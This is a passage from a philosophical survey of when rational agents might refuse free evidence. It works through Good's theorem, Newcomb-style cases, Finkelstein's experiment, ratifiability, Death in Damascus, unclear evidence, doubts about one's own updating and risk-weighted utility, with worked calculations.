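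If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, he learns that he also pays in the other round if he sees red there. The flash he sees now might then be a second-round flash that he rigged himself, which would make it uninformative. He could be in either of two sequences. If both flashes are red, only the first is informative and the chance of torture is 0.9. If the first was green and the second red, the two cancel out and the chance is 0.5. John doesn't know which round it is, so his credence is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is better news than not paying, so an evidential John pays. A causal John keeps his dollar because the coin has already landed.

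The figure of 0.9 depends on a disputed view about self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is. Some philosophers hold that self-locating evidence should never change one's credences about what the world as a whole is like. On that view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, the chance of that is 0.59 and his credence in torture is 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, so he has no reason to pay.

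Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject this view, but they change the example so that the view no longer matters. A second coin decides whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. After a dim red flash, his credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does, and they argue that all the major views of self-locating belief give these numbers. If torture is as bad for John as losing $1 million, the difference is worth about $33,000 to him.

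The repair assumes, harmlessly in the original, that John treats what he does on seeing a dim red flash as evidence of what he does on seeing a bright one. If he thought the two decisions were unrelated, he would not take paying now as evidence about the other round. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a set of bets that an evidential agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. He notes that the argument needs a similar assumption about decisions made with different but "symmetric" information. The assumption seems reasonable for John, who has no reason to care how bright the light is.

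Lewis said that the evidential theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, disputes the ostrich label. He distinguishes several senses of "ostrich-like", some of which fit every standard theory and some of which fit none. He prefers to reserve the word for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. The evidential theory wouldn't recommend the pill, because it evaluates acts using the agent's present credences, and taking the pill isn't evidence that things are in fact going well.

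That is a fair defence against the charge as Ahmed defines it, but it doesn't explain what John gets for his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer whose monitoring company offers, for a fee, to mix false warnings in with the true ones. Each warning would be less alarming, but the headaches would be just as frequent. Even an evidential agent would decline that offer, but it would be glad to learn that it had accepted in the past, since today's warning might then be false. Similarly, John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

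The argument from riches doesn't help him either. People who pay in John's position are tortured as often as people who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that changing the names in Ahmed and Price's argument for taking one box turns it into an argument against paying.

### The tickle defence

One reply to the smoking case is that smokers who feel the desire already have the evidence about the gene. The philosopher Ellery Eells made a similar argument about Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. He argued that the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice both result from the agent's beliefs and desires. The agent can feel their pull before it chooses, a feeling philosophers call the tickle. Once the agent has noticed it, its choice is no further evidence about what the predictor did.

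If Eells is right, the correlation disappears, and an evidential agent takes both boxes with or without the free look. The look is then worth zero to it, as it is to a causal agent, so it no longer has a reason to refuse the look.

The defence works only if agents know their own motives, as in the smoking case, and the predictor relied on motives they can detect. Wells supposes the forecast comes from a brain scan for some neural property. An agent might have that property without feeling any sign of it, and in that case its choice would still be evidence about the box.

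Skyrms raises the harder question of whether an evidential agent that lacked this self-knowledge would want to acquire it. Examining one's motives is a way of gathering free evidence, which an evidential agent can refuse. Suppose the agent expects that introspection would lead it to take both boxes, and that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about people who introspect. Introspection is then worth 11,000 and acting without it is worth 990,000, the same figures as for looking in the box. The tickle defence works for an agent that already knows its own motives, but it gives other evidential agents no reason to examine theirs.

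Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the defence cannot help John, because what matters in Torture is whether he actually paid, not whether he felt inclined to. This is right if John is certain that he always decides the same way, since no feeling could then stop his present choice from being evidence of his earlier one. They say that the example survives if he is less than certain, but that seems to depend on why he is uncertain. If John can already infer from a strong inclination to pay that he probably paid last time, handing over the dollar adds little evidence, and an evidential John who notices the inclination may as well keep his money.

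## Check whether looking is itself a symptom: the causal agent

An evidential agent may refuse free evidence because the choice it would make afterwards is bad news about something it cannot influence. A causal agent gives no weight to such news, but it can still refuse free evidence if looking is itself a symptomatic act. Skyrms proved that Good's theorem holds for causal agents under two conditions, which limit what the result of the evidence can change, but an agent can satisfy both and still refuse for this reason.

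### Good's theorem for causal agents

The proof of Good's theorem treated V(A and K), the value of doing act A in state K, as a single number. In many decisions, however, the act and the state only fix the chances of various consequences. Skyrms therefore breaks the number down into an average over the possible consequences C:

V(A and K) = Σ chance(C given A and K) × value(C and A and K)

Suppose a doctor must choose between a drug and an operation for a patient who has one of two strains of an infection, and the doctor has credence 0.5 in each strain. The drug has an 80 per cent chance of curing the first strain and a 30 per cent chance of curing the second. The operation has a 50 per cent chance of curing either. If a cure is worth 100, the drug is worth 55 and the operation 50. With a free test that identifies the strain, the doctor can use the drug for the first strain and operate for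 the second. This plan is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65, which is 10 more than the drug alone, so the test is worth 10.

Good's theorem carries over to such decisions if learning a result leaves every V(A and K) unchanged. Skyrms gives two conditions that together guarantee this:

- The result does not alter the value of any consequence. This is a precise way of saying that the evidence is free. A patient who so dreaded one diagnosis that a cure would be worth less after hearing it would break this condition.
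- The result informs the agent only about which state is actual, and does not alter the chance of a consequence given an act and a state. If the test also revealed an allergy to the drug, the doctor would have to revise the figure of 80 per cent.

Skyrms argues that anyone who applies the theory properly will satisfy the condition about chances, because the Ks should already include everything outside the agent's influence that affects those chances. The doctor should have started with four Ks, one for each combination of strain and allergy status.

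If both conditions hold, the proof runs as before, and Skyrms concludes that the theorem holds for "the most general form of causal decision theory". But the proof also assumes, beyond these two conditions, that an agent that learns E moves from c(K) to c(K given E). An agent that learns E by looking also knows that it looked, so its new credence is c(K given E and looking). The two are the same if looking is no evidence about K. Otherwise, the agent's credences after looking will not average out to its current ones, and the theorem no longer applies.

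### Finkelstein's experiment

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, showed that a causal agent in this position may turn down a free observation. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, gives a simplified version of Maher's example. Professor Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. If it wins, it gets both coins, together worth 50 cents, and if it loses, it pays $1. We can assign a utility of 1 to winning, −2 to losing and 0 to not betting. Before deciding, the agent may look in the white box for free, but not in the black one. Finkelstein has already predicted whether the agent will look, and he left the coin in the black box heads up if he predicted that it would.

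Suppose first that the coin in the white box gives no information about the coin in the black box. The agent thinks it is equally likely to look or not, and has credence 0.5 that the coin in the black box is heads up. This credence would be 0.75 if it looked and 0.25 if it didn't.

The bet is worth taking only if the agent's credence in heads is above two-thirds. Once the agent has looked, its credence is 0.75, and the bet is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25, so it will bet. If it doesn't look, it won't bet and gets 0.

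A causal agent can work this out before it decides whether to look. But looking does not change which side of the coin is up, so the agent evaluates the later bet with its present credence of 0.5, which makes the bet worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Not looking is worth 0, so the agent values the free look at −0.5 and would pay up to 25 cents to avoid it. An evidential agent uses its credence given that it looks, which is 0.75, so it values the look at 0.25 and takes it.

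Here only the causal agent refuses to look, whereas in Newcomb's problem with a look inside the box, only the evidential agent refused. The causal agent ignores the evidence that looking provides when it decides whether to look, but uses that evidence when it decides whether to bet. So before looking, it prefers not to bet afterwards, but after looking, it prefers to bet, even though it applies the same theory both times. Maher describes this as causal decision theory recommending against its own use for the later choice, and adds that if the agent could control that choice, it would never have reason to refuse a free observation.

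In this version, the agent's refusal doesn't depend on what it would see in the white box. It would still refuse to lift the lid if the box were empty, and it would refuse to tap the lid if tapping had the same correlation with the coin. So the agent is avoiding an act that will change its mind, not the contents of the evidence.

The agent's loss does not grow gradually with the strength of the correlation:

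| Credence in heads after looking | Will it bet? | Causal value of looking | Evidential value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Yes | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | Yes | −0.5 | 0.7 |

When Finkelstein's reliability is below two-thirds, looking does not change what either agent does, so it is worth nothing to them. Above two-thirds, the causal value of looking stays at −0.5 however reliable Finkelstein is, because it depends on the agent's present credence in heads.

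Maher also shows that a causal agent may take only one box in Newcomb's problem if it knows that it will use causal decision theory for its later choices. For example, suppose the agent can bet $10,000 at even odds on whether the million is there, after taking its boxes but before opening them. It would bet on the million if it had taken one box, and against the million if it had taken both. If its credence that the million is there is 0.9 before it chooses, it expects to gain $8,000 on the bet by taking one box and to lose $8,000 by taking both. This $16,000 difference outweighs the extra $1,000 for taking both.

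These cases also explain why general statements about causal agents and evidence seem to conflict. Neth is right to warn that Good's theorem does not apply under either theory when acts and states are correlated, since looking may itself be the correlated act. Nielsen's 2024 paper is titled *Only CDT Values Knowledge* (CDT is causal decision theory). A result of that form has to set aside cases like Finkelstein's, in which the causal agent refuses knowledge and the evidential agent accepts it.

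### The agent's forecast of itself

The figure of −0.5 also depends on q, the agent's credence that it will look. Its credence in heads is 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), so the causal value of looking is 1.5q − 1.25. This is −1.25 if the agent is sure it won't look, zero if q is five-sixths, and 0.25 if the agent is sure it will look. For an agent that is 90 per cent sure it will look, the value is 0.1, so it looks.

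So two causal agents with the same goal and the same opinion of Finkelstein can disagree about whether looking is worthwhile, only because one expects to look and the other doesn't. An agent that keeps updating on its own inclinations while it deliberates will tend to confirm its initial forecast. If it starts out thinking it is equally likely to look or not, it leans against looking, which lowers its credence in heads and makes looking seem even worse.

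An evidential agent's valuation does not shift this way, because its credence in heads given that it looks is 0.75 whatever q is.

### The published figures

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz makes Finkelstein only 60 per cent reliable. If the white box were uninformative, that would not be enough to produce a refusal, because the bet would be worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 after looking and the agent would not bet in any case. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz therefore lets the coin in the white box be evidence about the coin in the black box. An agent that looks is equally likely to see heads or tails. Its credence that the black-box coin is heads up will be 0.8 if it sees heads and 0.4 if it sees tails, so it will bet only if it sees heads.

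On these figures, the agent has a two-thirds chance of seeing heads in the white box if the black-box coin is heads up, and a one-quarter chance if it is not. At its present credence of 0.5, the causal value of looking is 0.5 × 2/3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 × (−2) = 0.083. The evidence in the white box is good enough to make up for the correlation, so a causal agent looks.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz raises Finkelstein's reliability to 90 per cent to produce a refusal, and calculates that looking is then worth −0.777. That number can't be right, because the calculation still uses 0.8 and 0.4 as the agent's possible credences after looking. Those average 0.6, but an agent whose credence in heads is 0.9 given that it looks must expect them to average 0.9. If the two results are equally likely, neither can leave its credence below 0.8. The agent will therefore bet whichever result it sees, so the causal value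 of looking is −0.5, as in the simpler version, and a causal agent still refuses to look.

### Ratifiable acts

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's main aim is to show that a different kind of causal agent does not have to refuse. This agent uses Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. To state the test precisely, we need the value that an act A would have by the credences the agent would hold if it had chosen some act B:

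U(A given B) = Σ c(K given B) × V(A and K)

An act A is ratifiable if no alternative B has a higher U(B given A) than U(A given A). To test this, the agent supposes that it has chosen A, updates its credences about the Ks accordingly, and then compares the causal values of all its options. Under principled ratificationism, it is never permissible to choose an act that fails this test.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent predictor, an agent that supposes it has chosen one box values that choice at 990,000 and values taking both at 991,000. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. If the agent supposes it has chosen both, it values that choice at 11,000 and values taking one box at 10,000. So taking both boxes is ratifiable, even though it is evidence of a smaller payoff.

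Here are the corresponding values in the simple version of Finkelstein's experiment:

| | Look, then bet | Don't look, don't bet |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing the agent looks | 0.25 | 0 |
| Supposing it doesn't look | −1.25 | 0 |

Looking and refusing are both ratifiable, because each is the better act on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. Principled ratificationism permits either one, whereas ordinary causal decision theory forbids the free look to an agent that thinks it is equally likely to look or refuse.

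### Why a free look is always ratifiable

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves, under seven assumptions, that looking always passes the test when the agent decides whether to look and then makes a further choice. Several of the assumptions are familiar, including that the evidence is free, that the agent correctly predicts its later choice, and that it regards its later credences as the product of learning rather than drugs or brainwashing. Another is that the acts available after looking are not themselves evidence about the Ks. The theorem therefore covers Finkelstein's experiment but not Newcomb's problem with a look inside, where the later choice is also evidence about the Ks.

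Two of the assumptions conflict. One, labelled (4), is that looking is evidence about the Ks, so that c(K given looking) differs from c(K). The other, labelled (5), is that not looking is no evidence about them, so that c(K given not looking) equals c(K). But the agent will either look or not look, so by the law of total probability

c(K) = c(looking) × c(K given looking) + c(not looking) × c(K given not looking)

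If we replace c(K given not looking) with c(K), as (5) allows, the equation reduces to c(looking) × c(K) = c(looking) × c(K given looking). Unless the agent is certain that it won't look, c(K given looking) must then equal c(K), which contradicts (4).

The figures for Finkelstein's experiment have this problem. The agent has credence 0.5 that it will look, 0.5 in heads, and 0.6 in heads given that it looks. Its credence in heads given that it doesn't look must therefore be 0.4, but (5) sets it at 0.5. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz does not discuss the conflict. A third option, such as leaving the experiment, could remove it, because the agent's credence in heads given that it leaves could be low enough to keep its overall credence in heads at 0.5. But the theorem concerns a choice between two acts.

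Fortunately, the proof needs neither assumption. Let p(K) stand for c(K given looking). These are ordinary credences that add up to 1, and an agent that looks and sees E will have credence p(K given E). Supposing that the agent looks, the value of looking is

Σ p(E) × (the value of the best act by the credences p(K given E))

On the same supposition, not looking is worth Σ p(K) × V(B and K), where B is the act the agent would choose without looking. An agent that looks can still choose B. By Good's theorem, choosing after learning E is worth at least as much as committing to any single act now, as long as we value both with the same credences p. So looking is worth at least as much as not looking.

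Dziurosz-Serafinowicz uses (5) only to cancel a ratio in the formula for the value of not looking. The ratio cancels without (5), because an agent that hasn't looked has the credences c(K given not looking). No step in the argument depends on looking being evidence, so (4) is unnecessary too.

The result is therefore correct, but it extends Good's theorem less than it may appear to. It is the same theorem applied to the credences an agent would have if it had decided to look. As Dziurosz-Serafinowicz notes, the standard theorem uses the agent's present credences instead.

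A companion claim, that refusing a free look can fail the test, depends more heavily on (5). In the example for it, an agent that supposes it won't look has credence 0.5 in heads and values looking at 0.083, so refusing is unratifiable. But with the consistent credence of 0.4, looking is worth 0.4 × 2/3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/4 × (−2) = −0.033, so refusing passes the test. The claim is still true in other cases. If Finkelstein is only 55 per cent reliable and the white box is just as informative, an agent that supposes it won't look has credence 0.45 in heads and values looking at 0.025, so it must look.

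### Choosing between two ratifiable acts

If looking and refusing both pass the test, the agent needs another way to choose between them, and it may end up refusing for the same reason as an ordinary causal agent. Skyrms mentions a rule proposed by the philosopher William Harper: choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected value by the agent's prior credences. In the simple version of Finkelstein's experiment, an agent following that rule compares −0.5 for looking with 0 for refusing, and refuses. An agent that chose between ratifiable acts by their evidential value would compare 0.25 with 0, and look.

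So we cannot say what free evidence is worth to a ratificationist until we know how it chooses when several acts are ratifiable. The 2023 theorem guarantees that the agent is permitted to look at the evidence, but not that it will look or would pay for it.

### When no act is ratifiable

The philosopher Andy Egan devised the best-known problem for the test in 2007. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, or do nothing. It would like a world without psychopaths, and it is fairly sure it isn't a psychopath itself. But it is also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and it would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

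Suppose pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −100 if it is, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that its credence that it is a psychopath is 0.05 now, 0.9 if it presses and 0.01 if it does nothing.

| | Press | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By its present credences | 4.5 | 0 |
| Supposing it presses | −89 | 0 |
| Supposing it does nothing | 8.9 | 0 |

An ordinary causal agent presses, but regrets the decision as soon as it has made it. Principled ratificationism forbids pressing, but it also forbids doing nothing, because once an agent has decided to do nothing, it becomes very confident that it is not a psychopath, which makes pressing look better. Yet most people think the agent should do nothing.

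The test can also select a poor option. In an example from Skyrms, a very good predictor has forecast which of three shells an agent will choose. If the predictor forecast the first shell, it put 10 cents there and nothing under the others. If it forecast the second, it put $10 under the second and $100 under the third. If it forecast the third, it put $20 under the third and $200 under the second. An agent that supposes it has chosen the second shell will prefer the third, and vice versa. Only the first shell is ratifiable, but choosing it almost certainly brings 10 cents, while people who choose the second or third usually get $10 or $20.

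Several philosophers, including Gallow in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, have softened the test so that an agent still has a permissible act. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether the resulting theories always permit a free look, but takes from Gallow a measure that helps answer the question. The "improvement news" of an act is how much better it is than its rival, supposing that the agent has chosen it. For the button, the improvement news is −89 for pressing and −8.9 for doing nothing. An agent that chose the act with the better improvement news would do nothing, which seems right.

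In Finkelstein's experiment, though, the same rule leads the agent to refuse to look, because the improvement news is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 for looking and 0 − (−1.25) = 1.25 for not looking. A rule that compares the two acts this way lacks the strict test's guarantee.

### Deliberating until the choice settles

Another response is to let the agent revise its credences as it deliberates, until it has no reason to revise them further. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the philosopher James Joyce endorses such a procedure, which leaves the agent indifferent between all the acts it still thinks it might choose. In the button case, the agent becomes indifferent when its credence that it will press is about 0.09, because its credence that it is a psychopath is then also about 0.09, and pressing is worth 0. The procedure therefore removes the agent's decisive reason to press without giving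 it a reason to refrain.

*Functional Decision Theory* criticises the procedure using a case called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, whose predictions are very reliable, waits in the city he predicts the man will choose. A causal agent that has finished deliberating still compares the two cities as if Death's location had nothing to do with its choice. It therefore behaves as if it had at least an even chance of surviving, although it knows that people in its position nearly always die.

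Deliberation of this kind gives the agent free evidence about what it is inclined to do. Skyrms argues that, because Good's theorem holds for causal agents, they should normally take this evidence into account. An agent that does so will become less inclined towards any act that looks worse as it gets closer to choosing it. So causal decision theory nearly requires an agent to choose ratifiable acts, even without a separate test.

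Skyrms says "almost" because the evidence may not be free. In one of his examples, a demon predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts money in the other one, $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. The more the agent leans towards one box, the better the other looks. If the agent never decides, it gets nothing, so it may do better to pick a box at once than to keep learning about its own inclinations. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after learning, but an agent that may never stop deliberating is not guaranteed a later choice.

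The tickle defence of the evidential theory relies on the same kind of evidence. The philosopher Simon Huttegger developed a version of it using Skyrms's own model of deliberation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that this version needs further questionable assumptions to reconcile the two theories, and that it needs more of them in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem.

Even if such a version worked, an evidential agent could refuse to consider its own decision, just as it could refuse to examine its motives. It would then be refusing evidence it needs to apply the ratifiability test.

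## Check how the agent learns and how it treats risk

An agent can refuse free evidence even if neither its acts nor its decision to look gives it any information about the states, because Good's theorem also depends on how the agent learns and how it ranks gambles. The agent might be unsure what it has just learned, or doubt that it will respond to the evidence sensibly. It might care more about bad outcomes than expected utility allows, or have no exact credences at all. The difference between causal and evidential agents doesn't explain these cases, because their formulas agree whenever the states are independent of the acts.

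### A witness on a bad line

Take again the agent that is 75 per cent confident that $100 is in box A rather than box B. A witness who is right 80 per cent of the time was worth 5 to it. Suppose the agent now has to hear the witness over a bad telephone line, and comes away thinking that the witness probably said "B". It cannot conditionalize on the witness's answer, because it isn't certain what the answer was. Jeffrey conditioning tells it what to do instead:

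c*(H) = Σ c(H given X) × c*(X)

Each X is an answer the witness might have given, c*(X) is the agent's credence in that answer after the call, and H is any other proposition, such as "the money is in A". The rule assumes that the call affects the agent's other opinions only through its opinion of what the witness said, so each c(H given X) stays the same.

The agent's credence in A would be about 0.92 if it were certain that the witness had named A, and about 0.43 if it were certain that the witness had named B. If the call leaves it 90 per cent sure that the witness named B, its credence in A becomes 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.43, or about 0.48, so it switches to box B by a narrow margin. If the call leaves it 90 per cent sure that the witness named A, its credence in A is about 0.87 and it takes box A.

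The philosopher Paul Graves proved in 1989 that Good's theorem extends to agents that learn this way. Skyrms sketches the proof. The agent may have no words for exactly what it heard, but it can describe in advance the credences it might end up with. "I will end up 90 per cent sure that the witness said B" is an ordinary proposition, so the proof can use it as the result of the experiment. For this to work, the agent has to trust its future credences. If p* is a set of credences that the agent might come to have, then for every proposition H

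c(H given that my future credences are p*) = p*(H)

So the agent's current credence in A, given that its credence in A will be 0.48 after the call, must be 0.48. An agent that meets this condition has the same current credences as one that will learn its future credences and conditionalize on them. The rest of Good's proof then holds as before.

Suppose the line always leaves the agent 90 per cent sure of one answer or the other. The agent now has credence 0.65 that the witness will name A, so Skyrms's condition requires it to have credence 0.6875 that it will end up 90 per cent sure of "A" (0.6875 × 0.9 + 0.3125 × 0.1 = 0.65). Taking the call is worth 0.6875 × 87.4 + 0.3125 × 52.2, or about 76.4, so the witness is worth 1.4 instead of 5. If the line never left the agent more than 85 per cent sure, it would take box A whatever it seemed to hear, and the witness would be worth nothing.

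Skyrms also shows that the theorem needs only the trust condition, not Jeffrey's rule. If the agent meets this condition, its credences may change for any reason, including a new thought about the problem, and it can still expect to choose at least as well afterwards. The prisoner about to get Khan's mindworm does not meet the condition, because he does not regard his future credences as the product of learning.

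A much milder distrust can also make the call harmful. Suppose the agent expects to overestimate the line's reliability, so that after the call it will be 90 per cent sure of an answer but right only 70 per cent of the time. If it ends up 90 per cent sure of "B", it will take box B. But its present credence in A, conditional on ending up that sure of "B", is 0.58, so it now regards the switch to box B as a mistake. By the same calculation, the call is then worth −1.9.

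### The unmarked clock

A glance at an unmarked clock can break Skyrms's condition without the agent making any mistake. Ahmed and Salow take the example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The clock has one hand, which the agent thinks is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

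Two of those three positions are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the hand is at an even number, when it is at an odd one. If the hand is at 52, the agent becomes two-thirds confident that it is at an odd number, and at every other position the agent also favours the wrong answer after a glance.

Suppose the agent can buy either of two bets for 60 cents. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other if it is at an even number. Without a glance, each bet is worth 50 − 60 = −10 cents, so the agent buys neither. After a glance, one of the bets seems worth 66.7 − 60 = 6.7 cents. The agent buys it and always loses. It can work this out in advance, so it values the free glance at −60 cents.

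On average, the glance leaves the agent's credence that the number is odd unchanged. That credence starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to end at one-third or two-thirds. But Skyrms's condition requires more than a correct average, and the glance fails it. Conditional on ending up only one-third confident that the number is odd, the agent can be certain that it is odd.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the agent cannot use this fact to correct itself, because it does not know what its evidence is. It gets the evidence "51, 52 or 53" only if the hand is at 52, so if it knew that this was its evidence, it could infer the exact position. For all it can tell, though, the hand is at 53 and its evidence is "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow accept that people naturally think they can tell what their evidence is. But people also naturally think that a glance at a clock works as described here, and both beliefs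 cannot be right. Ahmed and Salow leave that dispute open, because they aim to show that Good's theorem depends on how it is resolved.

Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent can act on evidence it is unable to identify. They use an ancient example in which a dog chases its quarry to a place where three paths meet. The dog smells that the quarry did not take the first or second path, and runs down the third. It acts rationally on its belief about the quarry, though it presumably has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

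They also describe a version of the clock in which the agent knows in advance what it will want to do. If the hand is at an odd number, the agent gets a slightly longer look and sees the exact position, but it cannot tell how long it looked. After looking, it will always favour the bet on an odd number, because it will be either certain or two-thirds confident that the number is odd. It wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, so the look is worth −10 cents on average.

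The example can fail if the agent's credence peaks at the true position. With credence 0.8 in the true position and 0.1 in each neighbour, the agent would buy the winning bet and gain 40 cents. Ahmed and Salow calculate that the problem arises, for some price of the bets, whenever the credence in each neighbour is above 0.25. To support the assumption, they imagine someone who repeatedly guesses the position after a glance, is right one time in three and is never off by more than one position.

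The same record of guesses could come from a case in which looking is harmless. Suppose a sensor displays the true position a third of the time and each neighbouring position a third of the time. If it displays 52, the agent has credence one-third in each of 51, 52 and 53, exactly as it would after a glance with the hand at 52, and it buys the bet on an odd number. Here the bet wins two times in three, so the reading is worth 6.7 cents. The agent knows which number the sensor displayed, so the possible readings form a partition and Good's theorem applies. Inaccuracy alone therefore gives an agent no reason to refuse a reading. The agent must also be unable to tell which evidence it got, which seems unlikely for a machine that can store and consult its readings.

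### Doubting one's own updating

An agent may conditionalize correctly every time and still not be certain that it will do so next time. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that some doubt of this kind is reasonable, since someone might have a stroke before the evidence arrives. Psychologists have also found many ways people misread evidence, such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after it has landed heads. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction too. And an agent that started with no doubt could never come to doubt itself, even if it learned that it had just taken a drug that impairs reasoning, because conditionalizing never raises a credence of zero.

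In Neth's example, someone will toss a fair coin twice. Ann can bet on heads or tails for the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. Before choosing, she can see the first toss for free. If she chooses without seeing it, she declines, because each bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50.

If Ann sees the first toss and conditionalizes, she will still decline, because the tosses are independent. But she has some credence, ε, that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. If she does, and the first toss lands heads, she will become 90 per cent confident of tails on the second. She will then take the bet on tails, because it will seem to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. By her present credences that bet is worth −0.5, so seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2. If ε is 0.1, she would pay up to five cents not to see the first toss.

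Ann's doubts change how we have to calculate the value of evidence. Good's proof calculates the value of her later choice from the credences she will have when she makes it. This is harmless if she will get those credences by conditionalizing. If she might not, she has to predict what she will choose after each result and value that choice by her present credences conditional on the result. Ann does this when she values the bet on tails at −0.5 rather than 0.7.

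The first toss has no bearing on the second in this example, so Ann loses nothing by ignoring it. Neth therefore gives a second example in which the evidence is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and if the first toss lands heads, Ann should have credence 2/3 in heads on the second. She can now bet at even odds to win or lose $1, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes, she will take the even bet on whichever side came up first, which is worth 1/3. If she puts too much weight on the first toss, she will make the reckless bet, which by her present credences is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2. Seeing the toss is therefore worth

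(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

which is negative once ε is above one-seventh.

Neth supposes that an overconfident Ann would become 90 per cent confident in heads. Both bets would then seem to her to be worth 0.8, so she might not choose the reckless one. The example works if she becomes slightly more confident. At 95 per cent, for instance, the reckless bet seems to be worth 1.4 and the even bet 0.9.

Neth also proves that for any agent with some positive credence that it will not conditionalize, there is some choice before which it should refuse free evidence. For example, suppose an agent should be 50 per cent confident in a proposition after getting some result, but might instead become 60 per cent confident. It will be offered a bet, valid only if that result occurs, that wins 9 if the proposition is true and loses 11 if it is false. Given that result, the agent now values the bet at −1, but after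 the lapse it would value the bet at +1 and accept. The evidence cannot help the agent with this choice, and might lead it to take a bad bet.

The proof assumes that every utility between 0 and 1 is a possible payoff, and that the agent's lapses are unrelated to which act is actually best. The second assumption excludes an agent that departs from conditionalization because it is clairvoyant, and therefore chooses better. Neth shows that, under the same assumption, doubt about updating never makes evidence more valuable.

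The general result depends on a choice tailored to the lapse, so it does not imply that an agent with slight doubts about itself should usually avoid evidence. In the second example, if Ann thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of being overconfident, she still values the first toss at 0.1, compared with 0.33 if she had no doubts. In most ordinary decisions, doubts of that size would make an agent value evidence less but not refuse it.

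Refusing information can be sensible when someone has good reason to expect a particular error in how they would use it. Neth suggests that this is why teachers grade papers without seeing the students' names. A teacher who knows that George got an A on his last paper may treat that as stronger evidence about the new paper than it is.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's possible outcomes are spread out, as well as about their average. Buchak thinks that a theory which allows this gives a better account of what it is to choose good means to one's ends. The theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, ranks a gamble's possible utilities from worst to best, u₁, u₂ and so on. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives the formula for a gamble's score:

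u₁ + Σ r(chance of getting at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

with the sum starting at the second-worst outcome. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, since it is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. The function r sets the weights. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of an improvement counts as only 25 per cent, so the agent is averse to risk.

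Suppose such an agent, with r(p) = p², can either do nothing or perform an act that gains or loses 1. Before choosing, it can get a free signal, which has a 0.4 chance of being favourable. The act has a 0.75 chance of a gain if the signal is favourable and a 0.25 chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a gain is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
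|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act without the signal | −0.1 | −0.595 |
| Act after a favourable signal | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Act after an unfavourable signal | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| Get the signal and act only if it is favourable | 0.2 | −0.1 |

After a favourable signal, the act scores −1 + 0.75² × 2 = 0.125, so the risk-averse agent will do it. After an unfavourable signal, it will do nothing. Before the signal arrives, this plan has a 0.1 chance of losing 1, a 0.6 chance of no gain or loss, and a 0.3 chance of gaining 1. The chance of avoiding a loss is therefore 0.9, and the plan scores −1 + 0.9² + 0.3² = −0.1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the signal is worth −0.1 to the risk-averse agent, which refuses it. An agent that maximises expected utility values the same signal at 0.2.

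The agent changes its mind because squaring the probabilities gives the gain and the loss different relative weights before and after the signal. At the start, a 0.3 chance of a gain adds 0.09 to the score, while a 0.1 chance of a loss subtracts 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A favourable signal raises the chance of a gain to 0.75, which adds 0.5625, and the chance of a loss to 0.25, which subtracts 0.4375. The gain is three times as likely as the loss both before and after the signal, but it outweighs the loss only afterwards.

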